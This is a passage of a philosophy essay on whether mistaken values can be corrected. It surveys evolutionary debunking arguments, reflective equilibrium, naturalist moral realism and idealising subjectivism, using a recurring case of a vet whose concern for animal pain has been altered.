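If truths about value had no influence on how natural selection shaped people's values, then most of their value judgements are probably false. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. There are so many possible values that it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had happened to push people towards the true ones.

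A realist may answer that people can reflect on their values, and that reflection might correct them. Street replies that reflection always assesses some value judgements by means of others. If selection has distorted all of these judgements, then people are assessing them with "contaminated tools". This is premise (4) applied to the whole species. Everyone is in roughly Mara's position after a thorough alteration, except that others can compare Mara with her earlier self.

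**Selection may instead have favoured people who grasped moral truths.** Parfit suggested something like this when he wrote that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival, which she calls the adaptive link account, holds that value judgements helped people's ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. For example, those who thought they should return favours did so, and therefore kept receiving them.

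Street thinks the adaptive link account is simpler, clearer and more informative. It does not have to posit independent moral truths, and once we know why returning favours was advantageous, adding that people ought to return them explains nothing further. The same argument does not work against perception. Believing there is a lion in the grass is useful mainly when there is one, so the explanation of the belief has to include the lion. The moral fact seems unnecessary to the explanation of a moral belief, as in Harman's example of the burning cat.

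Street takes the dilemma as a reason to give up realism, not to think that most moral judgements are false. Some realists have looked for a way to avoid both options. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's realism avoids the dilemma as Street states it, because it does not require a tracking relation, but that it faces a different version.

### Enoch's third factor

Enoch agrees that realists have to explain why people's moral beliefs match the moral truths as often as realists think they do. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), he reasons that there are two familiar explanations for why two sets of facts go together. One set may cause the other, or one may consist in the other. Robust realists can't explain the match between moral beliefs and moral truths in either way, but a third factor may be responsible for both. When air pressure falls,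 for example, the barometer drops and a storm arrives, although the barometer does not affect the storm.

Enoch's third factor is survival. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favoured creatures that did what helped them to survive and reproduce.
3. People tend to do what they judge to be good, so selection favoured a tendency to judge that what promotes survival is good.
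4. Given (1), many of the judgements that result from this tendency are true.
5. So selection pushed people's judgements towards the moral truth, although the truth did not cause the judgements and the judgements did not create the truth.

Enoch calls this a "pre-established harmony", after Leibniz's idea that God arranged for mind and body to agree without either acting on the other. Enoch's version doesn't require anyone to have arranged the agreement. Selection only needs to have given people some true starting points, not accuracy about morality in general, because they could become more accurate by reflecting.

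An obvious objection is that step (1) is itself a value judgement. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, notes that third-factor replies in general assume some substantive moral claim and use it to show that moral beliefs are mostly reliable. Yet selection would have led people to accept (1) whether or not it was true. Reflective creatures descended from lions could in the same way assume that killing a rival's cubs is somewhat good, and then argue that selection had led them to a correct belief.

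Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, thinks that the complaint proves too much, although he is a critic of non-naturalism. His argument is a form of the parity reply. When scientists explain how evolution made eyesight reliable, they assume that there are visible objects, and the explanation would fail if everyone were a brain in a vat. If they may assume that the physical world is roughly as it seems, people may assume the same of morality when they explain their moral knowledge. It also doesn't matter that evolution was unlikely to arrive at the truth, because a cause can explain an outcome that it rarely produces. For example, unprotected sex with a partner who has HIV usually doesn't lead to infection, but it can still explain one.

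I think this shows that Street has not proved most moral judgements false. I am less sure that it helps anyone correct a value, and Mara's case is a good test. After a thorough alteration, she can accept every step of Enoch's explanation, and she still thinks that survival is good, at least for human beings. She can add that selection would obviously favour caring about children and neighbours, but would favour caring about cats much less, so her old concern for cats was probably a side effect of instincts that evolved for looking after babies. Enoch's explanation would then seem to her to support the values she has kept and cast doubt on the one she lost.

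It also does not cover her overnight change, which was not caused by natural selection. She could construct her own third-factor account of why that change should have brought her closer to the truth. She might say that animals' pain does not matter, and that the change corrected her by making her stop thinking it did. This explanation is worse than Enoch's, because he uses one modest claim that nearly everyone accepts to account for many other judgements, whereas Mara just assumes the judgement in question. But with a little ingenuity she could find a more general premise, such as that only creatures who plan their lives have interests that count, and the difference would shrink.

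If animals' pain matters, the moral premise in Mara's account is false, and some philosophers would say that its falsity makes the account useless to her. Klenk argues that a third-factor reply defended by Andrew Moon succeeds only if externalism about defeaters is true. A defeater is something that takes away a person's justification for a belief, and externalists hold, roughly, that whether she has one can depend on facts outside her perspective. An externalist could therefore say that the old Mara had a good answer to Street and that the new Mara does not. But both would be reasoning from a premise that seemed true, and neither could use externalism to find out whether her answer was the good one.

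### Reflecting perfectly from monstrous judgements

Enoch relies on reflection to improve on whatever selection supplied. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), question whether the method of reflective equilibrium can be relied on in this way. They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. Nothing in Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement rules this out. The person applies the method impeccably and still believes in the requirement to kill.

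Kelly and McGrath think it would be absurd to call his conclusion reasonable just because he had followed the procedure correctly. On their view, as on Brandt's, the method doesn't guarantee that the judgements it starts from deserve to be believed. It can lead to justified moral beliefs only if some of those judgements already have more in their favour than being sincere and confident. For instance, the person might already know that they are true. But then the important question for moral epistemology is how he came to know this, and the method doesn't answer it.

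A defender can say that the man should have reflected more widely and considered the arguments against killing people too. But he may have considered them all and found them unconvincing. Scanlon concedes that even a conscientious search may not justify its results, which is most of what Kelly and McGrath want. His concession also means that reaching equilibrium doesn't show that a person's starting points were good.

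Mara's case is less extreme, which perhaps makes it harder. Many calm and intelligent people have believed that animals' pain matters little. Wide reflection requires her to read the literature containing their arguments, and if the alteration was thorough, she will find them persuasive.

### Whether the truth has to be coherent

Hayward argues that realists can't expect reflection to work even for most people, whose starting judgements are better than the random killer's. He rejects Street's conclusion that most moral judgements are probably false, but he thinks that people start with a mixture of truth and error. Favouritism towards kin helped people's ancestors, whereas a concern for global justice would not have. Cultures have also passed on very different moral codes, and some of these are wrong unless relativism is true. People today have no reason to think that they alone escaped such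 influences.

Reflection would then have to sort true judgements from false ones, and it can't do this by discarding whatever seems implausible. A medieval samurai would find judgements about honour more plausible than judgements about kindness, and if he started from honour, he might reject the beliefs he had got right. Hayward thinks mathematics is different, because false beliefs about numbers would hardly ever have been useful.

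Checking for contradictions doesn't help much either, since few moral judgements contradict each other. Someone who believes that there is a reason to bring about the most good, and also a reason not to lie, will sometimes feel torn, but both beliefs can be true. She would contradict herself only if she also held a stronger belief, such as that nothing ever counts in favour of a lie. She also can't reject a value because it looks bad in light of another. Insisting on liberty can look bad to someone thinking about equality, yet both may matter.

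In practice, philosophers look for moral theories that are not only consistent but also simple, systematic and free of conflict. Hayward's main argument is that non-naturalists have no right to assume that the moral truth has these features. If moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, they may be complicated and full of unresolvable conflicts. Parfit thought it would be a tragedy if there were no single true moral principle, but on his own view, the fact that this would be tragic does not make it less likely. Scientists also prefer simple theories, and Hayward allows that they may have learned from experience that simple theories in their field tend to be true, but nobody has had the corresponding experience with non-natural facts.

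He concludes that if moral truth is as non-naturalists describe it, philosophers' systems are no more likely to be true than the instincts and traditions they are meant to improve on. Anyone convinced that coherence makes a moral outlook better should therefore doubt that the goal of moral inquiry is non-natural truth.

Non-naturalists can reply that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, a principle nearly all of them accept. It limits what the moral truth can be, so reflection can use it to find mistakes. If Mara treated one dog's pain as important and ignored another's, and could find no difference between the dogs, she would know that at least one of her judgements was wrong. But this limit is loose, because no two real cases are exactly alike. A dog differs from a child in many ways, and the principle doesn't determine whether any of these differences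 makes the dog's pain matter less, so Mara could satisfy it while being equally indifferent to all dogs' pain.

Hayward's argument is also awkward because it relies on present-day judgements, such as that favouritism is often wrong, to identify the errors of earlier generations. A non-naturalist can ask how people came to see this if reflection has no tendency to find moral truths. Hayward answers that other processes could have led them to it, such as cultural change or side effects of useful instincts, and that none of these has any general tendency to get things right. That is possible, but he is still trusting present-day judgements for the sake of the argument while denying that anything made them trustworthy. The realist can fairly object to this, but would need to explain how reflection finds moral truths to settle the matter.

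### Starting from how things seem

Kelly and McGrath's objection is often summed up as "garbage in, garbage out". Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, try to answer it by explaining why the starting judgements are credible. They appeal to phenomenal conservatism, the view that if something seems true to a person, she thereby has some justification for believing it, unless she has a reason for doubt. If someone seems to remember leaving her car in the garage, and knows of no reason to distrust the memory, she can reasonably believe that the car is there. Ellis and McBrayer think that moral judgements work the same way, and that people should begin with whatever moral claims seem true to them, because they have to begin somewhere and have no better starting point.

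Ellis and McBrayer also use seemings to decide which judgement should give way in a conflict. They imagine giving each judgement a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it seems true. If one judgement has a strength of 0.8 and its negation 0.6, a person should, other things being equal, give up the weaker. If the two are equally strong and fit equally well with everything else that seems true to her, the choice is arbitrary as far as the evidence goes. She can apply the same test to her methods. If psychologists show her that the order in which she hears examples affects her intuitions, she has a reason to trust those intuitions less.

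This helps Mara somewhat after an isolated alteration. When her neighbour kicks his dog and she winces, it may seem to her, at least faintly, that the dog's pain matters. According to Ellis and McBrayer, that seeming is evidence, and she shouldn't dismiss it merely because it conflicts with her new indifference. Her memories and her idea of herself as a kind person may add to its weight. But suppose the dog's pain seems to matter with a strength of 0.4, and seems not to matter with a strength of 0.7. Unless her other judgements change the result, the procedure requires her to get over the wince, even though the alteration could have changed those strengths.

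If someone's values were so thoroughly altered that it seemed clear to her that a dog's pain does not matter, and nothing seemed to her to count against this, then under phenomenal conservatism she would have a justification for her indifference, much as Kelly and McGrath's killer would have one for his supposed duty. She might lose that justification if she learned that a drug had caused the change, but only if this seemed to her a reason to distrust her new view.

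Ellis and McBrayer concede that people may still put garbage into the method if it seems all right to them. They reply that scientists also rely on how things seem, and that even scientists trapped in a simulation would have justified beliefs. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people can be justified in trusting reflection, but justified beliefs can still be false. The scientists in the simulation would be wrong about nearly everything, and Mara may be justified in her belief about the dog and still be wrong.

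She may even be a convinced non-naturalist realist. If so, she will believe that there is a fact about whether the dog's pain matters, that she used to be wrong about it, and that she has since discovered the truth. Her realism commits her to admitting that she could be mistaken, which some anti-realists would not require of her. But to check whether she is mistaken, she still has to consult her intuitions, and all of them support her current view.

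## Naturalist realism: correction through needs and feedback

Naturalist realists take moral facts to have effects, as facts about human needs do. Someone who lives on crisps will become ill even if she believes that they are all she needs. Naturalist realists therefore think that acting on mistaken values can have bad results that count against those values, much as acting on mistaken beliefs can. If moral facts caused nothing, a mistaken moral intuition might never cause any trouble for the person who held it.

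Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, sets two conditions that facts must meet before a realist can use them to explain people's experience. First, the facts must be independent, meaning that they hold whether or not anyone thinks they do or has good reason to think so. Second, they must provide feedback, meaning that people can interact with them and that doing so influences what people perceive, think and do. These conditions resemble the two requirements on an external check, but the agent has to do less to receive feedback. Mara has to open the formulary to learn the right dose, whereas an unmet need can affect someone who has never thought about it.

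### Objective interests

Railton begins with what is good for a single person and leaves morality until later. What a person wants is a poor guide to her good, because she may be ignorant or confused. He therefore imagines giving an agent, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. He calls the improved agent A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself because their needs differ, since A may badly need information that A+ already has.

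His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would upset his stomach and dehydrate him further. Lonnie-Plus knows all this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

On Railton's account, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids because they are good for him, not the other way round. Lonnie has an objective interest in clear fluids because of facts about his body, his tastes, the drinks available and the effects of staying dehydrated, and those facts explain Lonnie-Plus's choice. Similarly, an ideally informed physicist might give a one-in-five probability to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium, but the laws of physics make that figure right, not her judgement. This order of explanation makes the account realist, although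 it shares with idealising subjectivism the difficulty of saying what a fully informed self would want.

Another traveller, Tad, has the same illness but wants clear fluids and drinks them. He recovers while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants matched his interests better. The two men's beliefs about their interests could not explain the difference alone, since Lonnie would feel no better if he had convinced himself that he needed milk. Sturgeon answered Harman with a test for explanatory relevance, and Railton adds a mechanism. So far, though, the mechanism concerns only what is good *for* someone, and Railton admits that a complete moral sceptic can accept that.

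### How frustrated needs change wants

Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk, and soon feels much worse. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up, which is also familiar, and drinks two bottles. Within a few hours his mood improves. He buys more for the night and wakes feeling much better. The next time he is ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or, if he can't find it, a local lime soda or the mineral water he used to scorn. After several such trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he feels this way, and he has developed an aversion to milk.

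Lonnie never needs to find out that he was dehydrated. Trial, error and association have moved his wants closer to his interests, without anyone having a theory about them. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. It suggests that premise (4) could be true but matter less than it seems to, because even if reflection has only the agent's present values to work with, other things change values too.

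A defender of the objection can reply that Lonnie's values never changed. He always wanted to feel well and only learned which drink would help, like the man who stopped valuing the yellow box when he learned that it held no chocolates. Railton's other examples are harder to explain this way. In one, an undergraduate who thinks he is cut out for mathematics takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy and comes to prefer a career in philosophy, which suits him better. He may well have come to care about something new for its own sake.

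In another example, a worker promoted from the shop floor to management becomes less inclined to respond to employees' grievances than he once wanted managers to be. This also counts as wants adjusting to interests, since his interests changed with his job. His former colleagues would hardly call the change an improvement. The mechanism moves a person towards what is good for him, which may be quite different from what is right.

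Evolution gives some reason to believe in the mechanism, since creatures that didn't tend to feel better when they met their needs would not have lasted long. Street's dilemma has less force here. Responding to needs, like responding to the lion in the grass, helps creatures survive because the needs are really there. But Railton claims only that the mechanism works well enough for people to get by. Wants can drift arbitrarily far from interests, and he thinks people commonly live out normal lives without recognising some of their most fundamental interests. Cultures can pool the experience of many lifetimes, but they can also teach people to want what is bad for them.

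### From one person's good to a social point of view

Railton extends the account to morality by adopting what he calls the social point of view, in which the interests of everyone potentially affected count equally. He holds that an act or practice is morally right to the degree that it approximates what would be rational from this point of view, given full and vivid information.

Railton then has to show that facts about what ought to happen can explain what does happen. A builder might say that a roof collapsed because the rafters ought to have been thicker. This explains the collapse because people build roofs to stay up, and heavy snow brings down weak ones. Railton thinks something similar, though much less reliable, happens in societies. If a society discounts the interests of some group, it creates potential for unrest, even if everyone, including the group, believes the society is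 just. Morale may fall and authority may weaken before anyone concludes that the arrangement is unfair. When members of the group protest, they press the society to give their interests more weight. His examples include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining.

He doesn't think justice always wins. Members of the group may have learned not to want what they need, or they may be too scattered or frightened to organise. Plantation slavery in the New World appeared late in history and lasted for centuries. He expects at most an uneven long-run trend towards including the interests of groups that can mobilise, and in some circumstances he would expect the opposite.

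A sceptic may say that power explains all of this, since people demand a better deal once they are strong enough, and calling that deal *right* adds nothing to the explanation. Railton can answer that rightness, as he defines it, consists in giving everyone's interests equal weight, and that disregarding some people's interests helps to cause the unrest. He offers his definition as a reforming one, to be judged partly by how useful the resulting theory is, and accepts that people can still ask whether what it picks out is really right.

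The greater difficulty is telling which unrest is evidence of a moral mistake. A privileged group about to lose its advantages may cause more unrest than a poor group that never had them. To interpret the unrest correctly, an observer needs to know whose interests the society was already discounting. On this account, that is a factual question, but they can't answer it by measuring how much unrest each group causes.

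### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) models goodness on properties such as health. "Healthy" refers to a cluster of features that tend to occur together, because some support others or because the same underlying processes maintain them. No single feature makes a person healthy, and there may be borderline cases that no further fact would settle.

Boyd holds that moral goodness is a cluster of the things that satisfy important human needs, along with whatever unifies them. Some of these needs are physical and medical. Others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another, and things like mutual respect, democracy and access to education help them do so. Actions, policies and character traits are good to the extent that they promote the goods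 or strengthen what unifies them. Boyd compares this to designing a car, where comfort, economy and performance can conflict. A good designer balances them, and better engineering allows more of each.

If this is right, people can learn about goodness by observing, among other things, themselves and how others fare under different institutions. Boyd treats political history as a series of natural experiments. He thinks, for example, that people could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after the first limited democracies had been established.

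Boyd also answers the worry that reflective equilibrium only makes people's starting views more consistent. Scientists, too, adjust theories, methods and observations to fit one another, and they make progress because some of their early theories were close enough to the truth. Seventeenth-century chemists were wrong about almost everything, but they were right that the properties of substances depend on stable particles. Boyd argues that people had a better start in ethics, because evolution explains why they can recognise many of their own and each other's needs. This is the kind of support for starting judgements that Kelly and McGrath found missing from the method itself.

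McPherson (2016), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism, Rationalism, and Non-Fundamental Epistemology*, describes a challenge to this comparison with science. Moral inquiry seems to need some armchair reasoning that the familiar sciences do not. Two people can share much of the same uncontroversial information about two political candidates and still disagree about which one it is right to support. It is also unclear what observation could settle whether some form of utilitarianism is the fundamental moral principle. McPherson thinks one form of naturalist realism can meet this challenge.

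Boyd thinks that agreement on the non-moral facts would remove almost all ordinary moral disagreement, and that many of the remaining questions have no determinate answer. Mara's case is a problem for this view because she and her former self agree about everything that happens in a dog's body and mind but disagree about whether its pain matters. A better understanding of *human* needs would not obviously settle this question, and it seems wrong to say that it has no determinate answer.

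Boyd also describes a situation in which his theory, as stated, would fail. There might be several stable ways of balancing human goods, each neglecting some of them. Communities might then shape their members' needs, because people feel a need more strongly if their upbringing has emphasised it. For instance, someone brought up to prize honour might suffer badly when insulted and take this as proof that honour matters. Boyd replies that this would be ordinary causal dependence, so there would still be facts about what each community's members need. This fairly defends the existence of those facts. But an external check must not depend on what it tests, and these needs would depend partly on the values they were supposed to correct.

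### What feedback could reach Mara

Suppose Mara's practice does well after her change. She gives painkillers when owners ask for them, and she sleeps better than she did when she sat up with sick animals. All her needs are met, so the wants/interests mechanism would not correct her values. A fully informed Mara might even advise her to stay as she is. Railton accepts this kind of result. He allows that some people may need unattractive things to flourish, and he would rather call those things immoral than insist that they can't be good for anyone.

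He can still say that Mara is morally mistaken, because rightness depends on more interests than hers. On his view, a person may be morally required to be more generous even if generosity would serve neither her aims nor her objective interests. He compares this with logic. A man may have contradictory beliefs about two half-forgotten acquaintances and no good reason to look for the contradiction, but at least one of the beliefs is still false. Mara could likewise be wrong and have no reason of her own to do anything about it.

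Boyd suggests how indifference might show up as a mistake. Most people use sympathy to work out how others are faring, and the same sympathy moves them to care. Someone who doesn't care about other people's welfare therefore probably lacks sympathy, and is probably worse at judging their welfare. If the same holds for animals, we would expect Mara to start overlooking pain, perhaps in a cat that sits quietly at the back of its cage, and to make worse diagnoses. But Boyd allows that some con artists and sociopaths may use a theory of psychology instead of sympathy, and Mara might likewise rely on her veterinary training. If she did start making mistakes, she could correct them by using a better pain chart, without caring more.

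The remaining possible source of correction is social pressure. A dog in pain can protest a little by whimpering, refusing food or biting. Mara can muzzle it, a small case of the repression that Railton says can keep discontent from having any effect. Dogs also can't organise. Railton sees the same problem with children and future generations, and suggests that other people may come to include the interests of such groups in their own, much as people take their future selves into account.

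Many owners do this for their pets. If Mara left a spaniel in pain, its owner could complain, and the licensing authority might discipline her. Her behaviour would probably change, and after enough practice she might begin to care again, by a route similar to Lonnie's. This is a real answer to the claim that nothing outside Mara could correct her. However, the pressure depends on how much people mind about an animal, not on how much the animal suffers, so it would protect the spaniel much better than a stray. In a town where everyone despised dogs, the same pressure could train a compassionate vet to stop caring.

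After a thorough alteration, Mara thinks that only human suffering matters, and she could quote Railton in support. He describes value as human value, and says that modern moral thought has come to reject any limit on moral concern "short of the species". A naturalist could extend the account to other animals, since facts about a dog's body make some things good or bad for it, just as facts about Lonnie's body do for him. But the dogs' protests won't show that the wider account is right. A naturalist would have to argue for it, for instance by saying that species is an arbitrary place to stop, and Mara would judge that argument by her altered values.

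On one test Railton offers, people should question a moral intuition, however firmly they hold it, if processes that push towards counting everyone's interests played no significant part in producing it. Indifference that appeared overnight, for no reason connected with anyone's interests, fails this test badly. If Mara can find out how she changed, and accepts the test, she has a reason to doubt her new indifference. She doesn't yet have a reason to return to her old concern, which might also fail the test if it was only a side effect of parental instincts.

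### Reward as evidence about one's own values

The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell propose another way for feedback to inform people about values. They suggest that the brain models the world as if there were such a thing as "my values", and learns about it from felt reward roughly as it learns about objects from sight. Their proposal is not a form of moral realism, because it concerns what an agent herself values and leaves open whether she is right to value it.

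Rewards can mislead us, just as our eyes can. Suppose the thought of eating ant larvae disgusts someone. She may know that she has an automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth, and conclude that her disgust comes from this aversion and is weak evidence about her values. If she tries the larvae and enjoys them, she may revise her opinion of what she values. Her feelings don't simply follow her opinion, so they can show that it was wrong.

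Wentworth compares reward to a television showing a computer-generated apple. No real apple exists, but a viewer can still learn about the one on the screen and predict that a spot on its skin will be there a moment later. If half the screen turns blue, she will conclude that the television is faulty, not that the apple has changed. In the same way, a person may treat a strange burst of reward as interference rather than evidence about her values.

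Without a real apple, it is unclear why the blue half should count as an error. A viewer could equally say that the image is now half blue. Addiction raises the same question. Suppose a drug gives a man more intense reward than anything else, and he has lost interest in his work and friends. He could say that the drug is interfering with the signal, and that he still values what he valued before. Or he could say that the signal now shows what he values most. Both descriptions fit every reward he has felt and can predict the same future rewards. He may strongly wish to be free of the drug, but he would then have to decide whether that feeling reveals his values or interferes with them. Railton could at least point to the harm the drug does to the man's health, which is a fact about his needs and not just another reward.

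After an isolated alteration, Mara could take her wince as evidence that she still values animals' comfort, or she could explain it away as a leftover reflex, like disgust at insects. A thorough alteration would change her rewards too. Wentworth accepts that when a person's rewards change for a long time, it makes sense to say that her values have changed. Mara would then be correct that she no longer values animals' comfort, and her rewards would give her no evidence that she ought to.

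## Idealising subjectivism: the better-informed self as the standard

Mara's needs are met and her rewards have changed along with her values, so neither her needs nor her rewards are likely to lead her to correct those values. She might look instead to what she would care about if she knew more and thought more clearly. People do something like this when they put off a decision until the morning. Idealising subjectivists hold that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to an agent, if and only if, *and because*, she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealised process. The attitudes might be desires, judgements or plans. The process might give her full information or a more vivid imagination, calm her down, or remove conflicts from her outlook.

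This view differs from realism in how it explains why things matter. A non-naturalist could agree that a fully informed Mara would care about the dog's pain, since she would then know that it is bad. On that view her caring would be a sign that the pain mattered, whereas a subjectivist thinks her caring would make it matter, at least relative to her. Railton's A+ looks similar, but on his account facts about A's interests explain what A+ wants.

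If the subjectivists are right, Mara's present attitudes don't settle what is valuable for her, so she can be wrong about it. It is less clear that she has an external check on those attitudes. She can't meet her fully informed self, and in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009), who defends theories of this kind, mentions the common complaint that nobody could know much about what such a person would want. She would have to guess, by reading, imagining and talking to people. The idealised self also has to be based on someone, and if it inherits her indifference, it is not independent of the state she wants to test.

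### Versions of the standard

Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), used an imagined observer as the standard instead of the agent's own improved self. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. On Firth's view, an act is wrong if any such observer would disapprove of it. Kawall stresses that on theories like Firth's, the observers' attitudes make acts right, so the observers are not just good at detecting which acts are right.

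Firth's observer is not an idealised version of Mara, so nothing that happens to her can change its verdict. But if even one qualifying observer could picture the dog's pain perfectly and remain unmoved, it would be false that every such observer would disapprove. Firth made an unmoved observer less likely by requiring the observer to be normal in other respects, but this builds the human temperament into the standard.

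Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), started from the agent's own desires and asked which would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the agent brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. A man who has dreaded dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his fear by dwelling on how rarely dogs bite. The therapy uses only facts and logic, with no moral persuasion, so that it doesn't presuppose the values it is meant to test. The test is weak because a desire can survive it just by being too deeply ingrained for facts to change, and Mara's indifference could survive for that reason alone.

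In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) defines values as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and conditions to be ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. After an isolated alteration, Mara may no longer want to relieve animals' pain but wish that she did. By this definition of valuing, she still values relieving it. Lewis also asks who "we" are. Mara's altered dispositions have little effect on what counts as a value if "we" means people in general, but they may determine it if "we" means only Mara and people like her.

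Rosati (1995) groups Brandt with Henry Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton as defenders of "Ideal Advisor" accounts of what is good for a person. According to Loeb (1995), such theories have survived many clever counterexamples because they fit two strong intuitions, roughly that a person's good should be something that could motivate her, and that she should be better placed to recognise it when she knows more.

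### How a value can be mistaken

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to idealising subjectivism but has come to doubt much of it. He gives several cases in which the view seems to make sense of error without appealing to independent moral facts.

- Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the "puppy" is a simple robot that feels nothing. He would stop caring about its happiness if he knew.
- Betty is passionate about a cause. She would reject the feeling if she realised that it came from a wish to impress a friend.
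- Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also thinks that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he had to give up one of these claims, it would be the last.
- Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes that she didn't want this.

Like the man who stopped valuing a yellow box once he knew that it held no chocolates, Alfred has made a mistake about how to get what he cares about, which almost any theory can explain. The other cases are harder to explain because the theory needs a rule about which attitude should take priority, and the facts don't supply one. Betty has to decide that the origin of a feeling counts against it, Giovanni has to give up one conviction to keep two others, and Harriet has to favour her wish over her desire.

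The theory also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. An agent might be perfectly informed and coherent and still want as much suffering as possible, or want only to eat bricks. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays might also stay indifferent after idealisation. Subjectivists can argue about which of these agents are possible, but they probably have to admit that some of them would be making no mistake.

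### The watch and the ice cream

Enoch, who defends robust realism, argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists have no good reason to idealise the agent. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to prefer a watch with a charged battery and a clean mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and a flat battery would be no defect. Realists can explain in the same way why they prefer calm and well-informed judges. Subjectivists can't, because they deny that there is an independent fact for the judge to track.

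Subjectivists could say that informed desires give more plausible answers than actual desires do. For example, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and the marriage would do her no good. Enoch replies that a theory needs a rationale besides giving the answers people hoped for. Subjectivists could also point out that people ordinarily trust their preferences more after imagining the options fully. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He allows that his argument does not work against subjectivists who offer their theory as a replacement for a confused way of thinking.

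Sobel answers that the process does track independent facts, but these are facts about what the options are like, not about which is better. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They are only trying to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, so they don't need to know beforehand which one ought to win. A desire that rests on a false impression is, in a sense, not for the option as it really is. The woman who longs for her sweetheart, for example, wants a marriage she could not actually have with him.

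Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start with actual desires, since they wanted to connect a person's good to what engages her. Sobel thinks a hypothetical desire can make that connection. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream, it suits her even if she has never thought of trying it. And it would be very odd for a traveller to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because the desires she might form seemed alien to her.

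This is a good answer to the charge that idealising is arbitrary, though the ice cream example may make it look better than it is. The taster presumably wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, so the test only helps her find the means. Sobel considers this complaint and points out that Enoch can't rely on it, because Enoch demands a rationale even from theorists who use information only to find means to an agent's existing ends. But this doesn't answer the complaint itself. A test for discovering what someone enjoys may be a poor model for deciding whether she should care about something regardless of enjoyment.

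It is also doubtful whether anyone could have an accurate impression of every option. Sobel himself had argued earlier that a person couldn't know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because after a few she could no longer experience one as a first kiss. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's related argument that people value things as they do partly because of the limits that full information removes. Murphy also reports Rosati's argument that an idealised self's desires would lack authority over the actual person.

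Mara doesn't obviously have a false impression, since she knows that the dog suffers and roughly how much. Perhaps she knows this only as a fact, like the boiling point of water, and would care again if she could feel exactly what the dog feels. Sobel's rationale would then explain why that new concern deserved more weight than her present indifference. But an accurate impression of pain doesn't always produce sympathy, since a torturer needs a fairly good idea of what his victim is feeling.

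### Who designs the process

Even if subjectivists have a good reason to idealise, they must still say which process to use. Carlsmith contrasts people with a robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in one place in its program. An engineer could make the robot far better informed without changing its goal, but she could also read the goal directly, without idealising. In people, beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and the process is supposed to determine what their values are, so nobody can pick the right process by checking that it leaves those values unchanged. Subjectivists also have to explain why a blow to the head that changes someone's values doesn't count as idealising.

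Giving a person full information is a larger change than it sounds, because no human mind could hold it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, called "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns that compute something for which humans have no concept. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he had gone through the process that produced galaxy Joe. It is hard to say whether galaxy Joe has recognised something precious or has only acquired values alien to Carlsmith's own.

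One way to choose a process is to look for one that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the natural candidate, because an agent who had it would have nothing left to learn about the world. But some people don't want to know everything, and it isn't obvious why the preferences of an all-knowing version of them should bind them. The idea would also, strangely, apply to animals. Someone deciding whether to put down an old dog would not usually consider what the dog would want if it became a god-like being that knew everything. What a person ends up valuing might also depend on the order in which she learned things. And if Hume was right that people can't learn what to want from facts alone, full information wouldn't be enough to teach them.

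Theorists can add requirements such as empathy, calm, or a particular balance between simple principles and judgements about cases, but each addition involves a value judgement. Carlsmith considers borrowing the standards of reasoning that work in physics and statistics, where people can check their answers. But he sees no reason why these standards should carry over to a subject that, according to the subjectivist, has no independent answer to get right. Hayward made much the same complaint about non-naturalists who favour simple moral theories.

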